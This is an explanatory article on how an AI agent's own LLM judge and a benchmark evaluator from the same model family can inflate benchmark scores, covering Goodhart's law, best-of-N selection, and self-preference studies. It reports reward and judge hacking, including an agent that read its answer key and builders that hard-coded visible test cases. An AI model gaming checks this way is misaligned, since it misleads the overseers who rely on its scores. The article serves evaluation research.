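# Score inflation when an AI agent's own judge and its benchmark's evaluator share a model family

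## An agent that grades itself and a benchmark that grades the agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine. Many of the tasks people give agents, such as writing a research report or a legal memo, have no answer key, so developers grade the results with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score another system's output. Agents now use these judges to decide which draft to keep or what to fix, and benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare systems, use them to score the agents. When the agent's judge and the benchmark's judge are the same model or closely related ones, a higher benchmark score may reflect better work, or only a better fit to what that kind of judge rewards.

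Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on the European heat-pump market. The agent writes eight versions, and its internal judge scores each out of ten. The scores average 7.0, and the agent delivers the version that scored 8.2. That version cites a source in nearly every sentence, but several of the sources do not support the sentences they follow. A benchmark then scores the report with a second judge, an older model from the same developer, which gives it 8.1. If both judges reward dense citation without checking the sources, the second score repeats the first judge's mistake and does not confirm that the report is good.

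The *inner judge* is the judge inside the agent, whose scores the agent uses to select, revise or learn from its own outputs. The *benchmark evaluator* is the judge that produces the reported score. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share training data, a base model or a training lineage, such as Google's Gemini models or OpenAI's GPT models. The model that writes the text being judged often belongs to the same family too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems that carry out and write up research, found that the reviewer inside such a system usually comes from the same family as the model that wrote the paper. For benchmark scores, though, the relevant relation is the one between the two judges.

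*Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a Google system with roughly this setup. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and drafts several variants of an intermediate result, such as the answer to a search query. An LLM judge scores each variant for helpfulness and comprehensiveness and writes a critique. The agent revises the variants, repeats the cycle, and then merges them. For long reports, the benchmark evaluator is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which compares each report with one from OpenAI's Deep Research on the same two criteria. Adding the judge-and-revise step raised the agent's win rate from 39.4% to 60.9% on one set of report tasks and from 24.5% to 59.8% on another. On three sets of questions with known answers, the same step added 3.8, 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points.

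That contrast is only suggestive, because win rates and accuracies are measured on different scales, and a loop that improves coverage should help a long report more than a one-line answer. Han and colleagues also checked their evaluator against human ratings of 200 of the agent's reports, which is more than most developers do. Human ratings of reports written with and without the step would settle the matter by showing whether people noticed the same jump.

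### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard an agent or its developer pushes outputs towards a high inner-judge score. There are four common ways to apply it. In *best-of-N selection*, the agent generates N candidates and keeps the one the inner judge scores highest, as with the eight reports. In revision, the agent redrafts its output using the judge's score and critique. In prompt optimisation, a search procedure rewrites the agent's instructions and keeps the wording whose outputs score best. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores are the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The report writer in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) learns this way.

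A judge can look reliable overall and still be poor at choosing between an agent's drafts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts with a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels. Selection by that judge captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help an agent choose between drafts for the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

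The general problem is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it". Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law originally concerned monetary policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks targeted a metric that had tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two fit the eight reports closely. In the regressional kind, measure and goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer ranks first partly because of error, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone.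 In the extremal kind, hard optimisation produces outputs unlike those for which the correlation held. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents optimisation pressure as a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and writes $f(\lambda)$ for the true reward of a system that trains on the proxy. If $f$ peaks at $\lambda^\star$, going from there to full pressure changes the true reward by $f(1)-f(\lambda^\star)$, which is negative whenever the extra optimisation lowered it. True reward may therefore rise with some optimisation pressure and fall as the pressure increases further.

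### How closely the two judges can be related

The inner judge and the evaluator overlap most when they are the same model with the same prompt. Apart from random variation between runs, they then make the same errors. The overlap is smaller when the prompts differ, because the evaluator's instructions may direct it to things the inner judge ignored, though the model's habits remain. Two different models from one family still share the developer's data and methods. It is easy to miss the overlap that arises when one judge has learned from the other's verdicts. A small open judge trained on the scores of a large commercial one has a different brand but may well make the same errors. Judges from unrelated families overlap least.

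The best evidence that it matters how closely the models are related comes from a neighbouring problem. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by one of three large models, then had the same large models judge the students against one another. Most pairings showed a bias towards the judge's own student, and the bias was larger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. The study looks at a data generator and a judge, whereas an agent's own judge and its benchmark's evaluator are both judges, so the result applies here only by analogy. The bias also varied between pairs of models from different developers. The bias score averaged 23.6% or more when GPT-4o was set against Google's Gemini 1.5, and under 2% when it was set against Meta's Llama 3.3. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o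 and Llama happen to favour similar answers.

Even judges from different model families are not fully independent. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that they still share much of the text they trained on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns against using one judge both to drive updates and to report results. It recommends a distinct configuration for the final report, such as a more capable model or a different rubric, but either choice could still leave the evaluator in the same family as the agent's own judge.

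### Which effect counts as metric coupling

An evaluator from the agent's model family can score the agent too high even without any optimisation. *Family preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own family's outputs higher than their quality warrants, called *self-preference* when the outputs are the judge's own. In *GAUGE* (2026), a judge from Anthropic's Claude family favoured Claude agents by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), a GPT judge ranked a model from its own family second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) notes that studies of this tendency mostly compare finished responses. Such comparisons cannot show what happens when an agent keeps revising its output to raise a judge's score.

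An agent can exploit its own judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) documents a self-improving defect-finding agent whose score rose through a change of wording alone, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. Telling exploitation apart from ordinary judge error requires a baseline. In the training experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the model answers 100 test problems twice at every tenth step, and the researchers count the wrong answers of each type that the judge accepts. They record exploitation only when the share of such answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks, so errors the judge made from the outset do not count.

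*Metric coupling* is the next step, in which exploitation of the inner judge carries over to the benchmark. The inner judge's errors are correlated with the benchmark evaluator's, so outputs that exploit the inner judge also score higher on the benchmark. Whether exploitation carries over has to be tested. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), wrong answers that came to fool two of the training judges also partly fooled a Llama judge not used in training, but those that fooled a third training judge hardly fooled the Llama judge.

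Some invented scores for the heat-pump report show how the effects differ. Suppose human experts would give an average draft 6.5 and the chosen draft 6.8, while the benchmark evaluator gives them 7.0 and 8.1. The evaluator's extra 0.5 for the average draft may be family preference, and it was present before selection. Selection then raised the evaluator's score by 1.1 and the experts' by 0.3. The difference of 0.8 is *inflation*, the part of a rise in benchmark score that isn't matched by a rise in true quality. A preference can add to inflation only if it raises some drafts' scores more than others', because an equal increase cancels out in the subtraction. If both judges share such an uneven preference, the agent will tend to select the drafts it favours. Family preference can therefore lead to coupling.

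The two judges' scores alone would never have revealed the 0.8. That took an *anchor*, a measure of true quality that uses no model judgment and that the agent cannot see, such as held-out tests, known answers or fresh human ratings. Keeping the anchor hidden matters as much as making it accurate. In another of the loops in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent read the answer key, and the developers caught this only because it passed a test case that no honest run could pass. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the anchor separate from the start. Its system evolves its own scoring metric to agree with ten reference items, and the researchers audit that metric against a held-out anchor that the system never reads. The University of New Hampshire page argues that only human judgment can serve as the anchor for long, because developers can put anything they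 build into an evaluator into a system as well. Developers can also train systems on old human ratings, so the ratings need to be fresh.

"Metric coupling" is not a settled term, and searching for it turns up little. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "coupling" for the dependence between a proxy metric and the intended goal, which is a different relation. Research on search engines mostly uses the term *circularity*. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reserves "LLM-Eval as a Ranker" for cases where the system and the benchmark use the same evaluator, and lists "LLM Narcissism" (family preference) and "Goodhart's Overfitting" as separate hazards. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) uses "circular judgments" for a model scoring text it generated, and adds that this can happen by accident, through a shared model or merely a similar prompt.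 Work on training usually uses the terms *judge hacking* and *reward hacking*, which normally refer to exploiting the training judge, whether or not the exploitation carries over to a benchmark.

### Overlap that benchmark authors report themselves

Some benchmark papers disclose an overlap between their judge and the systems they test. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, with Gemini 3 Flash marking each item of an expert-written rubric as met or not met. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight agents, and it came first with 24.0%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 23.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of self-preference but think it is small, because the judge sees the agent's output without the steps that led to it and because precise criteria leave less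 room for taste than a general question about helpfulness. They also compared the judge with human labels on 84 criteria applied to Gemini 3 Flash's own work, and found one wrong pass. This is somewhat reassuring, but one error in 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the check is too imprecise to confirm a one-point lead. The risk here is family preference rather than coupling, which would arise if an agent chose its answers by consulting its own Gemini judge.

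*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, called builders, on building or improving other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol grades the tasks that start from scratch, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grades those that extend an existing product. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that each judge shares a family with at least one builder. The rankings show no gross favouritism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led under the GPT judge, with 19.1 points against 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 31.6 under the DeepSeek judge. But in both groups of tasks, every finished agent also runs on the model that judges it. If a judge favours its own text, it would therefore tend to raise all the builders' scores together, affecting the level of the scores more than their order.

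AgentSWE also reports a gap between development and held-out scores that a reader could mistake for coupling. Builders see their agents' scores on two visible development cases and revise the agents in response. Eleven of the runs that started from scratch ended development at 90 points or more, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. The builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases, and one had written both cases into the code. Because this comparison changes the cases, it doesn't show how a different judge would have scored the same work. In a smaller, eight-task version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the builder, runtime model and judge, and it beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 33.5 to 23.1 on the tasks that start from scratch. Its lead could come from better building or from more favorable judging. Telling which would require at least having people or an unrelated model rescore the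 same agents.

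## How tuning to one judge raises another judge's score

When an agent selects outputs by its own judge's scores, the rise in its benchmark score is usually part real improvement and part inflation. A small mathematical model shows how large each part is under stated assumptions. Like the heat-pump scores, the model's numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model with two judges and N candidates

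Suppose an agent writes $N$ candidates for one task. Their true quality $Q$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $q$, so a larger $q$ means the candidates differ more. The inner judge and the benchmark evaluator each score a candidate as $Q$ plus an error. Both errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance $e$, and neither depends on $Q$. The correlation between the two errors is $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

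The agent keeps the candidate with the highest inner-judge score. Those scores have variance $q+e$, hence a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q+e}$. Write $m$ for the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, the winning score is then $m\sqrt{q+e}$ above the mean. Quality accounts for a share $q/(q+e)$ of the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions it accounts for the same share of the winner's lead. So the chosen candidate is better than an average one by

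$$\text{true gain} = m\sqrt{q+e}\cdot\frac{q}{q+e} = \frac{mq}{\sqrt{q+e}}.$$

The rest of the winner's lead is inner-judge error. The benchmark evaluator registers the true gain and, on average, repeats a fraction $r$ of that error:

$$\text{benchmark gain} = \frac{m(q+re)}{\sqrt{q+e}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{mre}{\sqrt{q+e}}.$$

Let quality and error vary equally, so that $q=e=1$, and let $N=16$. The true gain is 1.25. If the evaluator belongs to the inner judge's family and their errors correlate at $r=0.8$, the benchmark shows a gain of 2.25, of which 44% is inflation. With an evaluator from another family and $r=0.3$, the benchmark shows a gain of 1.62, which is still above the true gain. Both values of $r$ are assumptions, and the correlation between real judges' errors has to be measured.

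| Error correlation $r$ | True gain | Benchmark gain | Inflation | Inflation as a share of the benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 (another family) | 1.25 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 23% |
| 0.8 (same family) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |

The share in the last column is $re/(q+re)$, which doesn't contain $m$. Comparing more candidates therefore raises the true gain and the inflation by the same factor. With 1,000 candidates, $m$ is about 3.24, the true gain is 2.29, and the gain measured on the same-family benchmark is 4.13.

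A developer who suspects coupling might re-score the same finished outputs with a different evaluator. In the example, switching to the other family lowers the reported gain by 0.62. The inflation is larger, at 1.00, because the other family's evaluator also shares some of the inner judge's errors. If the two evaluators' errors correlate with the inner judge's at $r_1$ and $r_2$, the gap is only a fraction $(r_1-r_2)/r_1$ of the inflation, so two evaluators that shared the inner judge's errors equally would show no gap, however large the inflation. Within the model, the gap is a lower bound on the inflation, provided the second evaluator's errors aren't negatively correlated with the inner judge's. With real judges, the gap can exceed the inflation, because an evaluator that uses a narrower range of marks will report a smaller gain whether or not the first one was coupled.

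Comparing the benchmark's scores with the agent's own is even less informative. The inner judge's score rose by 2.50 and the benchmark's by 2.25, so 90% of the gain appears to be real, when only half of it was.

### Errors that fresh tests expose and errors that they repeat

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same kind of selection model to a different source of error. In each loop, a language model rewrites its own instructions, and each new version is scored on a small set of test questions and kept if it beats the current one. An exact rule marks the answers, so the error comes from which questions happen to be in the set. With 16 questions, the loops' final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions.

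Established prompt optimisers showed the same bias. GEPA, which revises instructions by reflecting on failures, reported a 38.8-point improvement on a question-classification task when it had 16 validation questions, but the real improvement was 19.2 points. On school mathematics, it reported a 6.2-point gain, but the program had become 0.9 points worse.

Using more questions reduces the error that comes from luck in the choice of tasks, and testing on new questions exposes it. Neither corrects a judge's systematic mistakes. An inner judge that overrates dense citation on the first 16 tasks will overrate it on the next 600, and so will an evaluator with the same bias. Held-out tasks therefore don't protect against coupling between the inner judge and the evaluator.

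Hu and Tang's experiments also give some idea of how far to trust the normal distribution. The true-gain formula is a version of the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep. Across nine settings, the formula predicted the ratio of true to measured advantage with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because such outliers don't fit a normal distribution.

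No analysis of the same two judges' scores, however many are collected, can show how much of a gain is inflation. In the worked example with $r=0.8$, each judge's scores have variance 2 and the two sets have covariance 1.8. Suppose instead that quality has variance 1.8, each judge's error has variance 0.2, and the errors are unrelated. The scores again have variance 2 and covariance 1.8, and selection again raises the benchmark score by 2.25, but here the whole gain is a real improvement in quality.

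Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version for any number of judges. If some quantity that varies from answer to answer is added to true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, every score stays the same, even though the errors the judges share have changed. Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy, because a shared error also makes them agree. Averaging a panel's scores removes only the errors its members don't share. An outside measure of quality can separate true quality from shared error, but it has to be accurate. Afrin and Shihab show that if a stronger model's scores stand in for true quality, the noise in those scores looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. This is why experiments that vary the inner judge and the evaluator independently still need an accurate outside measure.

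### Why average agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how well its scores agree with human ratings across a whole dataset. That figure does not limit how much selection can inflate a benchmark. If we add task difficulty to the model, all the candidates for an easy task are good and all those for a hard task are poor. When this task effect has a variance of 4 and the judge measures it perfectly, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at $\sqrt{5/6}$, or 0.91, across all tasks. Among the candidates for a single task, where selection takes place, the correlation is still $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71.

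The task effect adds the same amount to every draft of the same report, so the true gain is still 1.25 and the inflation is still 1.00. Increasing the task effect could bring the overall correlation arbitrarily close to 1 without changing either number.

Landesberg's best-of-4 data have this structure. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% in the judge's scores, which is why the correlation was so much weaker within prompts. Landesberg then ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and all showed the same kind of drop.

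| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the model predicts. A perfect judge would gain $m\sqrt{q}$ and an imperfect one gains $mq/\sqrt{q+e}$. The ratio of the imperfect judge's gain to the perfect judge's is $\sqrt{q/(q+e)}$, which is also the within-prompt correlation, meaning the correlation between the judge's scores and quality among candidates for one task. For all five judges, the recovered share lies within six percentage points of that correlation. The within-prompt correlation is therefore the number to ask a developer for, though developers rarely report it.

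The match breaks down when a judge gives too many equal scores. GPT-5, the judge in Landesberg's main test, could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the top score was almost never unique, so the final choice was often random. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on a set of matched pairs. Direct comparison is evidently not a dependable fix, though, because recovery was lower than with separate scores when judges compared all four candidates with one another, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini.

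A small pilot came closer to an agent's situation, because one model wrote all four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2, also from OpenAI, supplied the reference scores. The two models' scores correlated at 0.70 overall and 0.29 among candidates for the same prompt, but selecting candidates by GPT-4.1-mini's scores recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain in GPT-5.2's scores. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. It illustrates that a shared developer doesn't guarantee coupling, which requires the two judges to make similar errors about candidates for the same task.

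Testing a judge on answers of very uneven quality and calibrating its scores are two common ways to make it look better, but they have little or no effect on selection. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the candidates, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. Calibration rescales scores to match human ratings on average. Rescaling that preserved the order of the scores improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left recovery unchanged, because the same candidate still came first.

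There is some evidence that judges of research agents have the same weakness. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on scoring a verified agent run against one flawed alternative and on picking the verified run out of a set with four to seven flawed ones. Judges were less accurate with the larger sets. Part of the drop is due to chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. But agents that generate many candidates need their judges to do the harder task, so accuracy on pairs overstates how well those judges will perform.

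### When true quality falls

In the model, the true gain always grows with $N$, and even at $r=1$ the inflation only exaggerates a real improvement. Actual optimisation can raise the score without any real improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising answers against one reward model changes the score they get from another. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the large model's "gold" score. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

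They expressed optimisation pressure as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the model's original ones. For best-of-N selection the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the initial improvement and $\beta$ the damage. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting point by $d=\alpha/\beta$. Sixteen candidates correspond to a $d$ of about 1.35, and 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, to only about 3.2. An agent that compares a handful of drafts is therefore applying fairly mild pressure by this measure. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more of it.

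Gao and colleagues noted that normally distributed noise could not explain the fall in the gold score, because such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but never makes it fall. They attributed the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The gold model was closer to a related benchmark evaluator than to a strict anchor, because it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies and they were trained on its labels. People's opinion of the answers might have started to fall before the gold score did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

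Training the judge on more human data postpones the peak, though slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score reachable by selection grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range.

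Mathematical work links the fall to two features that the two-judge model excludes. One is heavy-tailed error, where extreme mistakes are far more common than under a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus an independent error and examine what happens as selection keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates weakens very slowly, and the goal keeps improving. With a goal between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, the goal improves at first and then falls back to its level without selection. By then, the top scorer nearly always has an enormous error, and its score carries almost no information about its quality.

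For the power-law case, they derive a rough rule for how much selection is safe. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can do harm. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-16 selection keeps roughly the top 6%, which requires about 0.998 by the same rule. No judge in Landesberg's table comes near that, but the rule describes a bad case, and real judges' errors may well be less extreme.

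Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models. One 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were approximately normal. This is mildly encouraging, because they also prove that true quality can keep rising with optimization pressure if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. However, they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality in practice.

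Dependence between quality and error is the other missing feature. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that with normal distributions it does limited damage. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, then requiring a high score $s$ raises expected quality to about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,s.$$

Their result assumes that quality varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Otherwise it can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ it equals $-0.25$, so every increase in the score lowers quality. Such a judge overrates bad work so much that it ranks candidates worse than chance, and quality declines from the start of optimisation.

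Selection does more harm when the judge's errors are both heavy-tailed and dependent on quality. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors occur mostly on poor outputs, and selection drives quality down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which quality falls without limit because the worst outputs have the most extreme errors. The errors in that case average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so checking the judge's average error separately on good and bad answers would not reveal the problem.

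These results describe a few of the possible patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises theoretical work on best-of-N selection in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on whether the judge wrongly scores the outputs that optimisation favours.

An LLM judge that marks out of ten has bounded errors, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but quality can still rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that one draft in a hundred contains a fabricated table of sources, that the inner judge gives every such draft a ten, and that these drafts are worse than average. A set of 16 candidates has a 15% chance of including at least one, and selection mostly improves the report. With 256 candidates the chance is 92%, and the agent nearly always delivers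 a bad draft. If the benchmark evaluator also gives these drafts a ten, the benchmark score approaches its maximum while quality drops. If the evaluator checks the sources, the benchmark score drops too, and the developer can go back to fewer candidates.

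## Do judges from one family make the same mistakes?

The worked example assumed that the correlation between two judges' errors, $r$, is 0.8 within a family and 0.3 across families. Researchers have measured two quantities that bear on those assumptions. One is $r$ itself, and the other is family preference, a judge's tendency to favor text written by models from its own family. They are easy to confuse, but measuring family preference doesn't measure $r$. For example, two Gemini judges might both miss the unsupported citations in a report by a GPT model, and neither would be showing family preference.

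### Preference for the family's own text

A judge from a strong model family should often vote for that family, because its answers are better. Comparing how often a judge votes for its own family with how often it votes for others can therefore be a very misleading measure of family preference, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pairing of families in both orders, and none saw its own output. By the vote comparison, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi hardly at all. However, Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families the result correlated with answer quality at 0.95.

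The corrected measure keeps the model that wrote the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, also a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average was 6.7. Controlling for answer quality, style and length barely changed the result, as did adding human verdicts on 248 comparisons. The human verdicts are rather noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

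Familiarity may partly explain the same-family preference. The judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token (a word or part of a word) to their own family's text as to other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of predictability to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't conclude that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make text both more predictable and more highly rated. If predictability is a cause, the preference can add to inflation, because an agent's drafts differ in how predictable they are.

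A stricter test is possible when software can check the answers, as it can for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which tests whether its code works. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges rubrics (lists of yes-or-no requirements). For each judge, they measured the false positive rate, the share of failed requirements that the judge marked as met. They then divided the rate for other models in the judge's family by the rate for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no family preference. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that software can't mark, they used the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

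| Judge in Pombal and colleagues | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1, and on HealthBench the Llama and Claude judges were harsher on their relatives than on other models. The exception is the 11.91, which means GPT-5 was almost twelve times as likely to pass a failed requirement in code from GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the test, as in code from unrelated models. The absolute effect is probably smaller than that ratio suggests. GPT-5 judged 97% of all LiveCodeBench requirements correctly, so its false positives were rare and a modest number of extra ones could multiply the rate.

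Strong coders also make subtler mistakes. To check whether this explains judges' apparent preference for their own code, Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by how hard all the judges found them. GPT-5's ratio for its own code was 20.2 overall and between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group. Subtle bugs therefore account for some of the apparent preference, and for GPT-oss-120B perhaps most of it. Familiarity didn't fully explain the preference either. When nine open-weight judges compared their own code with other code they found just as predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 for the most predictable quarter.

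The effect also appears in long answers to professional questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four developers on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

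Hiding the authors' names evidently doesn't prevent this bias. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges must be responding mainly to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it offers.

A judge's apparent bias toward its own answers also depends on whether it ranks or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can give everything low scores and still rank its own work near the top. For an agent choosing between drafts, the ranking matters more.

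Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average mixes each judge's own answer with its sibling's. We can roughly separate the two by also using the 1.22-position average for judges' own answers. Let $a$ be how many positions higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and $s$ the same for its sibling's answer. The 1.22 average compares each judge with the seven others, one of which is its sibling, so $a - s/7 = 1.22$. If the family average gives every pair equal weight, then $(a+s)/2 = 1.27$. Solving these gives $a \approx 1.4$ and $s \approx 1.2$, which would mean that judges favoured a sibling's answers nearly as much as their own.

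Two judges from one family differed from the other judges in the same direction, which is indirect evidence of shared error. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the family's judges could have been right and the others wrong.

### Preference or difficulty?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most reported self-preference is ordinary judging error. Self-preference experiments usually take questions the judge answered wrongly and count how often it votes for its own answer over a better one. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge answers to it, and might then vote for anyone's wrong answer.

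One baseline for measuring self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The opposing answer stays the same, and the judge then votes again. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

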